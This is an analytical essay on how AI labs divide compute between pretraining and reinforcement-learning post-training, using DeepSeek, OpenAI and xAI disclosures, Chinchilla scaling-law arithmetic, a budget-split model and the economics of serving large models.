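Epoch AI estimates that until about September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The ratio was even higher for DeepSeek-V3, released that December. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 Nvidia H800 chip-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training. At the report's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the total cost was about $5.6 million, including $10,000 for post-training.

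Part of that post-training was distillation from DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models. The 5,000 hours are far too few to include the RL used to train those models.

DeepSeek later published the cost of training R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, training R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 H800s, R1 itself took another 80 hours on the same number of chips, and producing the supervised fine-tuning data took 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* led with that price but noted that it excluded the roughly $6 million spent on the base model. All of R1's training took 5.5% as many chip-hours as V3's pretraining.

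R1-Zero's RL was a much smaller fraction of V3's pretraining in operations than in chip-hours. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts averaged 10,000 tokens each, its RL would have taken 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.5% of pretraining, although it used 3.8% as many chip-hours. The chip-hour percentage would then be nearly eight times the FLOP percentage. That is about twice the ratio Nesov estimated, so four may be too low for the RL systems of early 2025.

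Before DeepSeek released these figures, outsiders had guessed much higher. Epoch AI cited an estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1's RL, about 20% of V3's pretraining compute. To do that many operations in the hours DeepSeek reported, each H800 would have had to run faster than its peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. If the chips ran at a more realistic 30% of that peak, the estimate was about four times too high. Every figure for OpenAI's RL compute relies on the same kind of guesswork, and OpenAI has published far less about its models than DeepSeek had published about R1 at the time of that estimate.

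A year after V3, DeepSeek was spending more on post-training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining, and its abstract attributes the model's roughly GPT-5-level performance to the extra compute. If the percentage refers to V3's original pretraining, 10% is about 266,000 chip-hours, which is nearly twice R1's total but still only about $530,000.

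The 10% figure is ambiguous. The paper's introduction applies it to all post-training, while the results section applies it to RL alone. If "cost" means money or chip-hours, which is the most natural reading, 10% becomes about 2.5% in FLOP by Nesov's ratio. DeepSeek also used large-scale RL to train separate specialist models in six areas, including mathematics, programming and web search, and then trained the final model on their answers. It is unclear whether the 10% includes training the specialists.

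The RL share is even harder to define for DeepSeek's V4 (2026). DeepSeek again trained specialists with RL, but it replaced the RL stage that used to follow with a form of distillation. In this stage, the final model writes its own attempts and learns to match the probabilities that more than ten specialists assign to each token. V4's RL share therefore depends on whether the specialists' RL runs count, since the final model had no RL stage of its own. The distillation also takes compute. Generating an attempt, running a teacher over it and training on it takes 2 + 2 + 6 operations per parameter for each token, the same total as GRPO with a frozen copy.

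Pretraining compute grew as well. The larger V4 model has 49 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, which took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times as much as V3. An amount of RL compute equal to 10% of V3's pretraining would be only 3% of V4's. RL's percentage can therefore fall because a lab used more compute for pretraining, even if it didn't cut RL.

### OpenAI, xAI and others

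OpenAI's main disclosure about RL compute is a chart from the o3 launch video. It plots scores on the AIME mathematics competition against training compute, and shows that the final o3 was trained with ten times as much compute as o1. The presenters did not say what the compute axis covered, but Epoch AI concluded that it almost certainly shows RL alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart scores around 25% with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be very surprising if the axis included pretraining.

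The tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 isn't enough to work out how much either model used. If their bases took the same compute to pretrain, and o1's RL used 1% of that amount, o3's would have used about 10%; if o1's used 0.1%, o3's would have used about 1%. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending allowed for a range of 1% to 30% of the base models' compute for training the reasoning models.

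People close to the industry described RL budgets as small in the first half of 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that January that every company was still spending little on RL, and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. He said companies were working to raise this to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. In June, two months before GPT-5, Patel and Kourabi (2025) still described labs' RL spending as generally small next to pretraining in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*.

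xAI became the exception a month later, when it launched Grok 4 and said that it had run RL at the scale of pretraining on its cluster of 200,000 chips, with more than ten times the compute it had used for RL before. If half of Grok 4's roughly $500 million training cost went to RL, xAI spent about 850 times as much on RL as DeepSeek spent on R1. But xAI didn't say whether it was comparing FLOP or chip time. If the chip time was equal, RL accounted for about a fifth of the FLOP.

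| Model | Disclosed or estimated RL compute | Compared with pretraining | Unit of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | under 0.01% | FLOP |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | 140,000 H100-hours | under 1% | FLOP |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 101,000 H800-hours | 3.8% | chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | no total | over 10% | "cost" |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | no total | about equal | not stated |

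Epoch AI worked out the first two rows from the developers' reports. Microsoft's run had only 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and eight attempts at each problem. Both models still scored well, and Nvidia's was comparable to R1 and o1. But each had first gone through supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by another company's model, o3-mini for Microsoft and R1 for Nvidia, so they benefited from RL that other companies had done. A strong reasoning score is therefore poor evidence that a developer used a lot of compute on RL, for GPT-5 as much as for Phi-4.

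### Costs outside the published run

Most developers report compute only for the run that led to the released model. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes a model for Indian languages, reports 763 chip-hours of RL out of about 53,000, or 1.4%. The RL figure covers a single run of 40 steps. Unusually, the paper also lists what its figures exclude, including tests, discarded runs, retries and ablations (experiments that remove one ingredient to see what difference it makes).

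Failed runs can add a lot to the compute spent on RL. The Cantonese team's main RL stage took 1,697 chip-hours, or 2,472 (46% more) including failed attempts. All the team's other training took 327 chip-hours. Counting only successful runs, RL was 84% of the team's chip time, compared with 1.4% for the Indian model.

Both teams did "continued pretraining", meaning that they trained an existing base further, and neither total includes the original pretraining. With that included, RL would be a very small part of either model's training, so the two percentages don't show that one team valued RL sixty times as much as the other. R1's 147,000 hours also leave out DeepSeek's earlier experiments, which tested its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model using older A100 chips.

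RL also needs practice problems, and making them uses compute before training starts. DeepSeek-V3.2 had about 85,000 prompts for its agent training. To build the coding tasks, DeepSeek started from millions of bug reports and fixes on GitHub and had an agent set up a working copy of each project, with tests to check whether a fix worked. For 4,417 general tasks, such as planning a trip within a budget, another agent wrote the task, the tools and the checking program. DeepSeek then kept only the tasks that its model could solve at least once in 100 tries. An estimate based on the final run's steps and tokens would leave out the compute used for all those attempts.

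By 2026, synthesising data and environments (simulated settings in which a model acts and gets feedback) had become central to post-training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a post-training effort that went almost entirely into this work.

A small dataset can take more compute to build than its size suggests. Alibaba's Qwen team used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in one RL stage, but Patel and Kourabi point out that each question had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still within its reach, and that finding such questions takes repeated runs of the model. Labs also spend money on more than AI chips. They pay people with doctorates to write problems and marking schemes, and they run most environments on ordinary servers.

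### Where the rest of a company's compute goes

Final training runs account for only a small part of what a lab spends on compute. In 2024, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference, meaning running its models for users. It also booked $1 billion for research compute, as one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research compute for 2024. OpenAI did not explain how it separates research from training, so Epoch combined them into $5 billion for research and development.

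Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. The total was about $500 million, mostly for GPT-4.5. The other 90% or so of the spending went to experiments, trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

The spending data come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections. The data also presumably omit what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products, which affects the inference figure but not the research and development figure.

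Denain and Wu repeated the calculation for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found a similar pattern to OpenAI's. Both companies published their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Company | Period of spending | Compute for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
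| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, final runs make up about 12% of MiniMax's research and development compute, though Denain and Wu call that a lower bound. The table measures compute in dollars. The final runs' share would be higher if measured in operations, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs.

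Epoch AI, relying on projections reported by The Information, estimates that OpenAI spent about $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025, up from $5 billion. Compute for serving users grew faster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference, after research had taken nearly three-quarters the year before. OpenAI's computing capacity rose from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. For 2026, it committed to spending about $50 billion on compute, roughly triple its total compute spending in 2025.

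By a rough estimate, GPT-5's final training run cost only $120 million to $280 million, or 1% to 3% of OpenAI's 2025 budget for research and development compute. The estimate uses Epoch's median of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the whole run, with RL using 10% to 200% as much compute as pretraining. It also assumes that H100s cost $2 an hour and run at 30% of peak speed in pretraining and, following Nesov, at a quarter of that speed in RL. GPT-4.5's final run probably cost more, but Epoch thinks GPT-5 took more compute to develop once experiments are included.

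OpenAI thus seems to have made its final run smaller while nearly doubling its research spending. This complicates Greenblatt's argument, because the shift towards RL is supposed to show where OpenAI put its resources. Even if RL took most of the compute in GPT-5's final run, it would account for at most a few per cent of the research budget. Much of the rest could have gone to pretraining experiments. If OpenAI did try and fail to scale up pretraining, as The Information reported, the money for those attempts came from the same budget, but they would not be counted in GPT-5's training compute.

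## Why the next dollar may go to reinforcement learning

A lab can shift money from pretraining to reinforcement learning (RL) while still believing that pretraining works. If it has already spent a hundred times as much on pretraining as on RL, the next dollar will probably improve the model more when spent on RL, even if each tenfold increase in pretraining still helps as much as the last one did.

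### The Chinchilla law

The best-known formula comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted one curve to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The formula is usually called the Chinchilla law, after a model the team built to test it.

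Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the DeepMind team had rounded the original constants too coarsely and that its fitting program had stopped too early, which the team confirmed. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from the colours in one of the original charts, fitted the curve again and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

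A developer with a compute budget C, where C ≈ 6ND, gets the lowest loss by growing the model and the dataset together, so that both penalties shrink at the same rate. The part of the loss that training can remove, L − E, is called the reducible loss. It then falls as a power of compute:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α + β)) = C^(−0.178)

Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.178), or 0.66, a fall of 34%. The next tenfold increase removes another 34% of what is left. With Hoffmann's unrounded constants, the fall is 30% per tenfold increase.

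The table applies the refitted constants to some familiar amounts of compute. The first row uses GPT-3's actual size and data, 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and the others assume the best split of compute between parameters and tokens. OpenAI's true losses will differ because they depend on its data and on how it divides text into tokens.

| Pretraining run | Compute | Reducible loss | Total loss |
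|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.191 | 2.009 |
| GPT-4's compute | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.083 | 1.900 |
| 10 times GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.055 | 1.872 |
| 100 times GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 0.036 | 1.854 |

Increasing compute to ten times GPT-4's lowers the loss by 0.028, and another tenfold increase lowers it by a further 0.019. The second increase costs ten times as much as the first but lowers the loss only two-thirds as much, so each dollar brings about a fifteenth of the improvement. Pretraining has always had diminishing returns per dollar, even in the years when people were impressed by its results.

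These figures rely on extrapolating the formula a long way. The largest of Hoffmann's fixed-budget runs used 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a seven-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs, including the Besiroglu reconstruction, and searched for other curves that fit each set at least as well as the one the standard procedure had picked. At 300 times the largest run's compute, the curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. A lab planning a run ten times larger than its last one has a much easier problem, but even a lab with private data knows its returns from pretraining only roughly.

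### Splitting a budget between pretraining and RL

Now suppose a lab can spend money on either stage, and that each tenfold increase in either adds a fixed amount to some score:

performance = a·log(P) + b·log(R)

P is spending on pretraining and R is spending on RL. With logarithms to base 10, a is the number of points gained by multiplying pretraining spending by ten, and b is the same for RL. The gain from one more dollar of pretraining is proportional to a/P, and the gain from one more dollar of RL is proportional to b/R. Dividing the second by the first gives

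(b/R) ÷ (a/P) = (b/a) × (P/R)

If the lab has spent 100 times as much on pretraining as on RL, P/R is 100, and the next dollar does more when spent on RL unless a is more than 100 times b. The lab should keep favouring RL until the two gains are equal, which happens when P/R = a/b.

Epoch AI finds that scores on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, rise by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, so let a be 12. Let b be 3, which makes RL a quarter as effective per tenfold increase. Suppose the lab has spent $100 million on pretraining and $1 million on RL. Another $1 million of pretraining adds 0.05 points. Spending that $1 million on RL instead doubles the RL budget and adds 0.9 points, about 17 times as much.

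The best split of the same $101 million is four to one, or $80.8 million for pretraining and $20.2 million for RL. A model trained this way scores 2.8 points higher than one trained with the original split. To gain those 2.8 points from pretraining alone, the lab would have to spend another $71 million.

In this example the lab cuts its pretraining budget by a fifth, although pretraining works as well as before and is four times as effective as RL per tenfold increase. An outsider who saw the cut could conclude that RL had the higher marginal return. At a starting ratio of 100 to 1, that implies only that b is more than a hundredth of a, so the outsider could not conclude that a had fallen or was smaller than b.

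Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research makes both kinds of claim in consecutive sentences. The first is that pretraining seems to deliver weaker returns than it did historically. This is a claim about a, and OpenAI's choice of where to spend is weak evidence about it. The second, inferred from GPT-5, is about pretraining's marginal returns relative to RL, and a shift in OpenAI's spending would be reasonable evidence for it.

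### Where the two-term model breaks down

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the formula implies that a model with no RL is infinitely bad and that the first dollar of RL is infinitely valuable. Both implications are false, and replacing log(R) with log(1 + R/R₀) removes them, where R₀ is the spending at which RL starts to follow the logarithmic curve. If R₀ is $10 million in the example above, the advantage of the next RL dollar drops from 25-fold to a little over twofold. The next dollar is still better spent on RL, but a 100-to-1 ratio overstates the advantage if the early spending achieves little.

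The logarithmic form also fails at the high end, because a test score cannot go above 100%. For pretraining, it fits the middle of the range reasonably well, but below about 10²⁴ FLOP most models in Epoch AI's GPQA data did no better than guessing. There was much less evidence about RL in 2025. Epoch AI knew of no rigorous research on how reasoning training scales, and relied on charts from OpenAI and DeepSeek in which accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of RL compute.

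A more serious weakness is that the formula adds the two terms, as if RL worked equally well on any base. RL can reinforce only what the model already gets right some of the time, so a better base should raise b. Amodei has made the same point, saying that labs scaled models up because the small ones were not clever enough for RL from human feedback. Adding a term c·log(P)·log(R) would capture this. Each dollar of pretraining would then become more valuable as R grew, so a lab that had just scaled up its RL would have a new reason to improve its base.

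Both a and b also depend on the task. RL helps a lot with competition mathematics and very little with guessing where someone took a photograph, so a lab selling a coding assistant would choose a different split from one selling a general chatbot. The split should be measured in money or chip time, because those are what a lab divides. By Nesov's estimate, a ratio of 100 to 1 in FLOP is about 25 to 1 in chip time, so the next dollar does more in RL unless a is more than 25 times b.

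### Epoch AI's estimate of a tenfold saving

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* is the best-known attempt to measure RL and pretraining on the same scale. It estimates how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

Epoch fitted an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's non-reasoning models. It then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score and divided it by GPT-4o's pretraining compute. On GPQA Diamond, the ratio was about 9. Epoch repeated this for two mathematics tests and for other pairs of models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ratios ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from, so by the central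 estimate, reasoning training raised scores much more than spending the same compute on pretraining would have.

In its later article on GPT-5, Epoch AI expressed the estimate in dollars. Suppose OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. With the new reasoning techniques, it could get the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. The total would fall from $202 million to $22 million.

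The $200 million is an illustrative round figure, and Epoch's own guess at GPT-4.5's cost is more than twice that. Epoch also warns that the tenfold saving is a rough estimate based on little data, that it depends on the benchmark, and that it leaves out the cost of experiments.

A larger caveat is that reasoning models score higher partly because they write much more before answering, so the estimate doesn't measure the gain from training alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and turning on extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20. When Epoch compared the model with and without extended thinking, training and longer outputs seemed to contribute about equally. If the two effects multiply, a tenfold gain is roughly threefold from each. The threefold gain from longer outputs isn't a saving in training, since the developer or the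 customer pays for the extra tokens with every question.

Some of the model pairings are also guesses. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet is just Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, and o3's base is uncertain too. Epoch thinks its estimate could be too low because the curve doesn't account for improvements in pretraining methods during the period. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch examined showed essentially no gain from reasoning. OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing and editing when it compared an early o1 with GPT-4o.

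The post-training budget in the dollar example also stays at $2 million throughout. Only the method changes, so the example shows the value of an invention, not of the next dollar spent on it. In the two-term model, the invention adds a one-off bonus equal to a, the gain from ten times as much pretraining. Whether more RL spending is worthwhile depends on b. Epoch claims that tripling post-training compute had become at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, which would make b at least as large as a. If so, at a ratio of 100 to 1, the next dollar would produce at least 100 times as much gain in RL as in pretraining. The tenfold estimate doesn't establish this, but RL could be far less effective than Epoch claims and still be the better use of that dollar.

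### Eight months from 1% to parity

The advantage of having spent very little on a training method disappears as spending rises. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei called January 2025 a "crossover point", with a powerful new method at the very start of its curve. In his example, spending rises from $0.1 million to $1 million, an increase of only $0.9 million. If the curve is logarithmic, going from $100 million to $1 billion gives the same gain but costs an extra $900 million.

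Epoch AI cites an estimate that labs could increase reasoning training tenfold every four months, which is also the gap between o1 and o3. At that rate, RL that starts at 1% of pretraining would reach 10% after four months and 100% after eight. The table holds pretraining fixed and shows how quickly the advantage of spending the next dollar on RL instead of pretraining disappears.

| Months | RL spending as a share of pretraining | Gain from the next RL dollar, relative to pretraining, if b = a | The same, if b = a/4 | Rise in the total budget if RL triples |
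|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 | 25 | 2% |
| 4 | 10% | 10 | 2.5 | 18% |
| 8 | 100% | 1 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 12 | 1,000% | 0.1 | 0.025 | 182% |

At the start, a lab can triple its RL spending with little effect on its total budget, but once RL spending equals pretraining spending, tripling it doubles the total. If RL is only a quarter as effective as pretraining per tenfold increase in spending, pretraining becomes the better buy again in less than six months, when RL spending passes a quarter of pretraining spending.

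Eight months is the shortest time this could have taken, and most labs seem to have taken longer. Epoch dates the change to about September 2024, which would put parity in May 2025. That is two months before xAI announced it, and DeepSeek was still only a little above 10% at the end of the year. The growth rate also comes from one pair of models at one company, which was looking for the cheapest improvements first.

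Once RL is as large as the rest of training, it can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch put the total's growth at about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase in RL would take about 20 months instead of four. In the two-term model, a lab that has reached its best split increases both kinds of spending in proportion, so pretraining starts to grow again. A method that saves money may not lower pretraining budgets for long. Amodei argues that when training becomes more efficient, companies spend the savings on a smarter model because it is worth so much to them.

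In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow gave two further reasons to expect a return to pretraining. The first is that RL has to cover many subjects separately, and training in one can make a model worse at another. The second is that a model that reasons at great length is expensive to use, so at some point a larger model that needs fewer tokens becomes cheaper.

### Had pretraining itself become less effective?

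So far, *a* has been held constant. The rival explanation is that *a* fell, and that labs turned to RL because larger pretraining runs had stopped producing the expected gains. Several news reports in November 2024, nine months before GPT-5, supported this explanation.

The Information reported that GPT models were improving more slowly and that OpenAI was changing its strategy in response. Bloomberg followed with *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*, which NDTV also carried. Its sources said that Orion, the model OpenAI later released as GPT-4.5, had missed the company's targets and did badly on coding questions unlike those in its training. Google's next Gemini was below internal expectations. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found it better than the previous version, but by less than its size and cost warranted.

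*OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, Reuters, 2024) reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, believed the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. His view carried weight because he had been one of the strongest believers in larger runs. He had also just founded a company to pursue an alternative. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, also expected diminishing returns from pretraining in 2025, according to Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*.

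People with a stake on the other side disagreed. Hours before GPT-4.5 came out, Mark Chen of OpenAI told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that the model was proof "we can continue the scaling paradigm". SemiAnalysis wrote that Claude 3.5 Opus had scaled as expected, and that Anthropic had withheld it from release to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and judge Sonnet's answers.

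Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* points out that these accounts of Opus can both be true. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus and $15 for Sonnet. A new Opus could have improved exactly as much as expected and still not been worth five times the price of Sonnet, particularly once Anthropic had passed much of the new model's ability on to Sonnet. The article also argues that Opus probably wasn't dramatically better, because customers would have paid almost any price for a model that was. That seems right, but it is evidence about how useful Opus was compared with Sonnet, not about whether it improved as much as expected, since the expected improvement may have been modest.

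The Information compared Orion's improvement with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 67 times as much compute. For Orion, OpenAI was aiming for only ten times GPT-4's compute. By the Chinchilla calculation above, the first jump lowers the loss by 0.109 and the second by 0.028, about a quarter as much. Orion's improvement should therefore be much smaller even if the scaling law still holds. OpenAI's staff knew the compute figures and were disappointed anyway, which suggests something more was wrong, though their targets may have been for products rather than loss.

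The most direct public test is a post by tmychow that fits benchmark scores to pretraining compute for eight text-only Llama 3 models, then extends the trend to GPT-4.5. Meta released the eight models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months in 2024, so differences in training methods between them should be fairly small. GPT-4.5 scores on or above the trend. This assumes it used ten times GPT-4's 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining compute.

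Epoch AI's figure of 12 points on GPQA Diamond per tenfold increase in compute allows a similar check. GPT-4.5 used perhaps 2 to 11 times as much compute as GPT-4o, which should add between 4 and 13 points. In Epoch's tests, the first GPT-4o scored about 49% and GPT-4.5 about 70%, a gain of 21 points.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of pretraining. GPT-4.5 had newer post-training than GPT-4o, and OpenAI's post-training may have been better than Meta's or more closely aimed at these tests. As one reader told tmychow, it is hard to know without access to the base models. The Llama line also has to be extrapolated about sixfold beyond its largest model. Still, if pretraining had largely stopped working, GPT-4.5 would have needed large gains from other sources to reach the line, and it did not use long reasoning, which could have provided them.

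### Lower loss and greater usefulness

The 2024 reports described coding failures, missed expectations and models that weren't worth their price. None said that pretraining loss had stopped falling as predicted. Loss can fall as predicted while a model's usefulness improves more or less than expected.

In the Chinchilla table, ten times GPT-4's compute raises the typical probability of the correct next token from 15.0% to 15.4%. This averages over all kinds of text, and the formula doesn't show which predictions improve. A programmer will hardly notice the gain if it comes mainly from rare names and obscure facts, but the effect could be large if it comes from steps in reasoning, because small errors compound over long tasks. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 95% raises its success rate on a 20-step task from 12% to 36%.

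RL trains the useful part directly, without spending effort on predicting the rest of the internet. So for a company that earns its money from coding and research assistants, b can be high even when a, measured on the same tasks, is modest. That would be a good reason to prefer RL even if every pretraining run had reached its predicted loss.

### A shortage of new text

The returns to pretraining could really have fallen if developers were running out of text. The Chinchilla law assumes that the amount of training data can grow with the compute budget. Hu and Tong reported that developers had already used up the easily accessible data, and two of Bloomberg's sources blamed Orion's weak coding partly on a lack of code to train on.

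Under the law's refitted constants, the optimum at GPT-4's compute is about 456 billion parameters and 7.7 trillion tokens. If no more text existed and all additional compute went into a larger network, the first tenfold increase in compute would cut the reducible loss by 28%, instead of the 34% possible with more text. The second would cut it by only 18%, and later ones by even less, because the part of the loss caused by limited data would not shrink.

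Developers can stretch their data by repeating it or by having a model paraphrase it. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured what such tokens are worth by adding a term to the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + η·D′)^β

D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens, and η is the value of each one as a fraction of a new token's value. In models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, η fell as D′ grew, and it fell faster in larger models. The total value of the repeated or paraphrased tokens levelled off. Extrapolating from these results, Qin and colleagues expect paraphrasing to add almost no value for models of 7 billion parameters or more, at least when a small model does the paraphrasing, as in their experiments.

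Frontier models are hundreds of times larger than any model in those experiments, and labs have better ways of making synthetic data, so the result may not carry over. But it shows how a could fall gradually, with the first tenfold increase past the limit looking nearly normal. GPT-4.5 was a step of about that size. It landed near the trend, but that doesn't rule out a data shortage that would have hurt the next run much more.

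## Other reasons a lab might keep a smaller base

A lab may release a model on a small base even if it thinks highly of pretraining. A bigger model may be too expensive to run, the lab may be short of chips or time, or its attempt at a bigger model may have failed. If OpenAI would have kept a small base regardless of its view of pretraining, then GPT-5's base is not evidence of that view.

### Serving hundreds of millions of people

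By August 2025, 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). If each received 10,000 tokens of output a week, or about twenty ordinary answers, the total would come to about $55 billion a year at GPT-4.5's price of $150 per million output tokens, and $3.6 billion at GPT-5's price of $10. OpenAI's prices include a markup, but even if GPT-4.5 cost only a quarter of its price to run, OpenAI would spend about $14 billion a year on this output. Its entire compute spending in 2025 was roughly $17 billion.

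Altman told reporters that month that OpenAI had better models than GPT-5, but "we just can't offer them, because we don't have the capacity". This is the most direct evidence that serving costs held OpenAI back. But he did not say whether those models had larger bases or simply reasoned for longer, and he was also arguing that OpenAI should spend trillions of dollars on data centres. The company had doubts about the cost of GPT-4.5 from the start. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reported that, at launch, the company was still deciding whether to keep offering the model to developers.

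Serving costs explain why a very large model could not be ChatGPT's default. They explain less well why OpenAI didn't sell a large reasoning model at a premium, since the company already had a $200-a-month subscription for heavy users. Epoch AI also doubts that serving costs were decisive, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it into a smaller one.

### Why a model that outgrows its hardware is slow and expensive

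Much of the cost of running a large model comes from reading its weights from memory for each new token, rather than from arithmetic. In a mixture-of-experts model, different requests use different parts of the network, so a busy server reads nearly all the weights on every pass. The cost therefore depends on the total number of parameters as well as the number active for each token.

An operator pays for chips by the hour, so *Token economics* (2026) calculates the cost of a token as the cost of one pass divided by the number of requests sharing it. A server with eight H100s costs about $16 an hour. If the weights fill half its memory, reading them takes about 10 milliseconds. This alone costs $44 per million tokens with a single request, but 44 cents with a hundred.

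Each request also needs its own memory. The model stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written in a key-value cache, which grows large with long documents and long reasoning. A bigger model leaves less room for these caches, so fewer requests can be processed each time the weights are read.

When a model no longer fits on one server, the operator has to split it across several. Chips inside a server are linked fast enough to work on the same layer of the network together, but the links between servers are slower. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, assumes that each server holds consecutive layers and that a request passes through the servers in turn.

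Let N be the number of servers and T the time a chip needs to read its entire memory, and suppose that weights fill half of that memory. Each server takes T/2 to read its weights. At any moment only 1/N of the requests are at a given server, so reading their caches takes T/2 in total over the whole line. The time for one pass is then:

time per pass = N × T/2 + T/2 = (N + 1) × T/2

Nesov's target is 80 tokens a second. He assumes that guessing several tokens ahead triples the speed, so each pass can take up to 37.5 milliseconds. For an H100, T is about 20 milliseconds, so the model can span two servers. At four bits per weight, half the memory of two servers holds 1.3 trillion parameters.

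The table shows the same calculation for later hardware. The last column is Nesov's estimate of the best model size for the pretraining compute leading labs had, assuming eight times as many total parameters as active ones.

| Year | Hardware | Memory per linked group | Groups allowed | Largest model at 80 tokens a second | Best size for the year's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | H100 server | 0.64 TB | 2 | 1.3 trillion | about 1.3 trillion |
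| 2024 | H200 server | 1.1 TB | 1 | 1.1 trillion | 4.2 trillion |
| 2025 | GB200 rack | 14 TB | 2 | 27 trillion | 7.2 trillion |
| 2026 | GB300 rack | 20 TB | 1 | 20 trillion | 10 trillion |

In 2024, labs had enough compute to train models about four times as large as they could serve at this speed. The size they could serve rose sharply with the GB200 rack, which links 72 chips as tightly as a server links eight. OpenAI developed GPT-5 while these racks were still scarce.

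Nesov thinks GPT-4.5 probably had about 7.2 trillion parameters, the size given for 2025. By his method, a model that size would need twelve H100 servers and produce about 24 tokens a second. On five servers with newer B200 chips, it would produce 44 tokens a second, and on a single GB200 rack, up to 125.

The difference in cost is even larger. Twelve H100 servers have about 4 TB left for caches, but the assembly line divides the requests into twelve groups, and each full reading of the weights produces tokens for only one group. If each request needs a 10 GB cache, 34 requests share the cost of each reading on the H100 servers, compared with about 1,040 on the rack.

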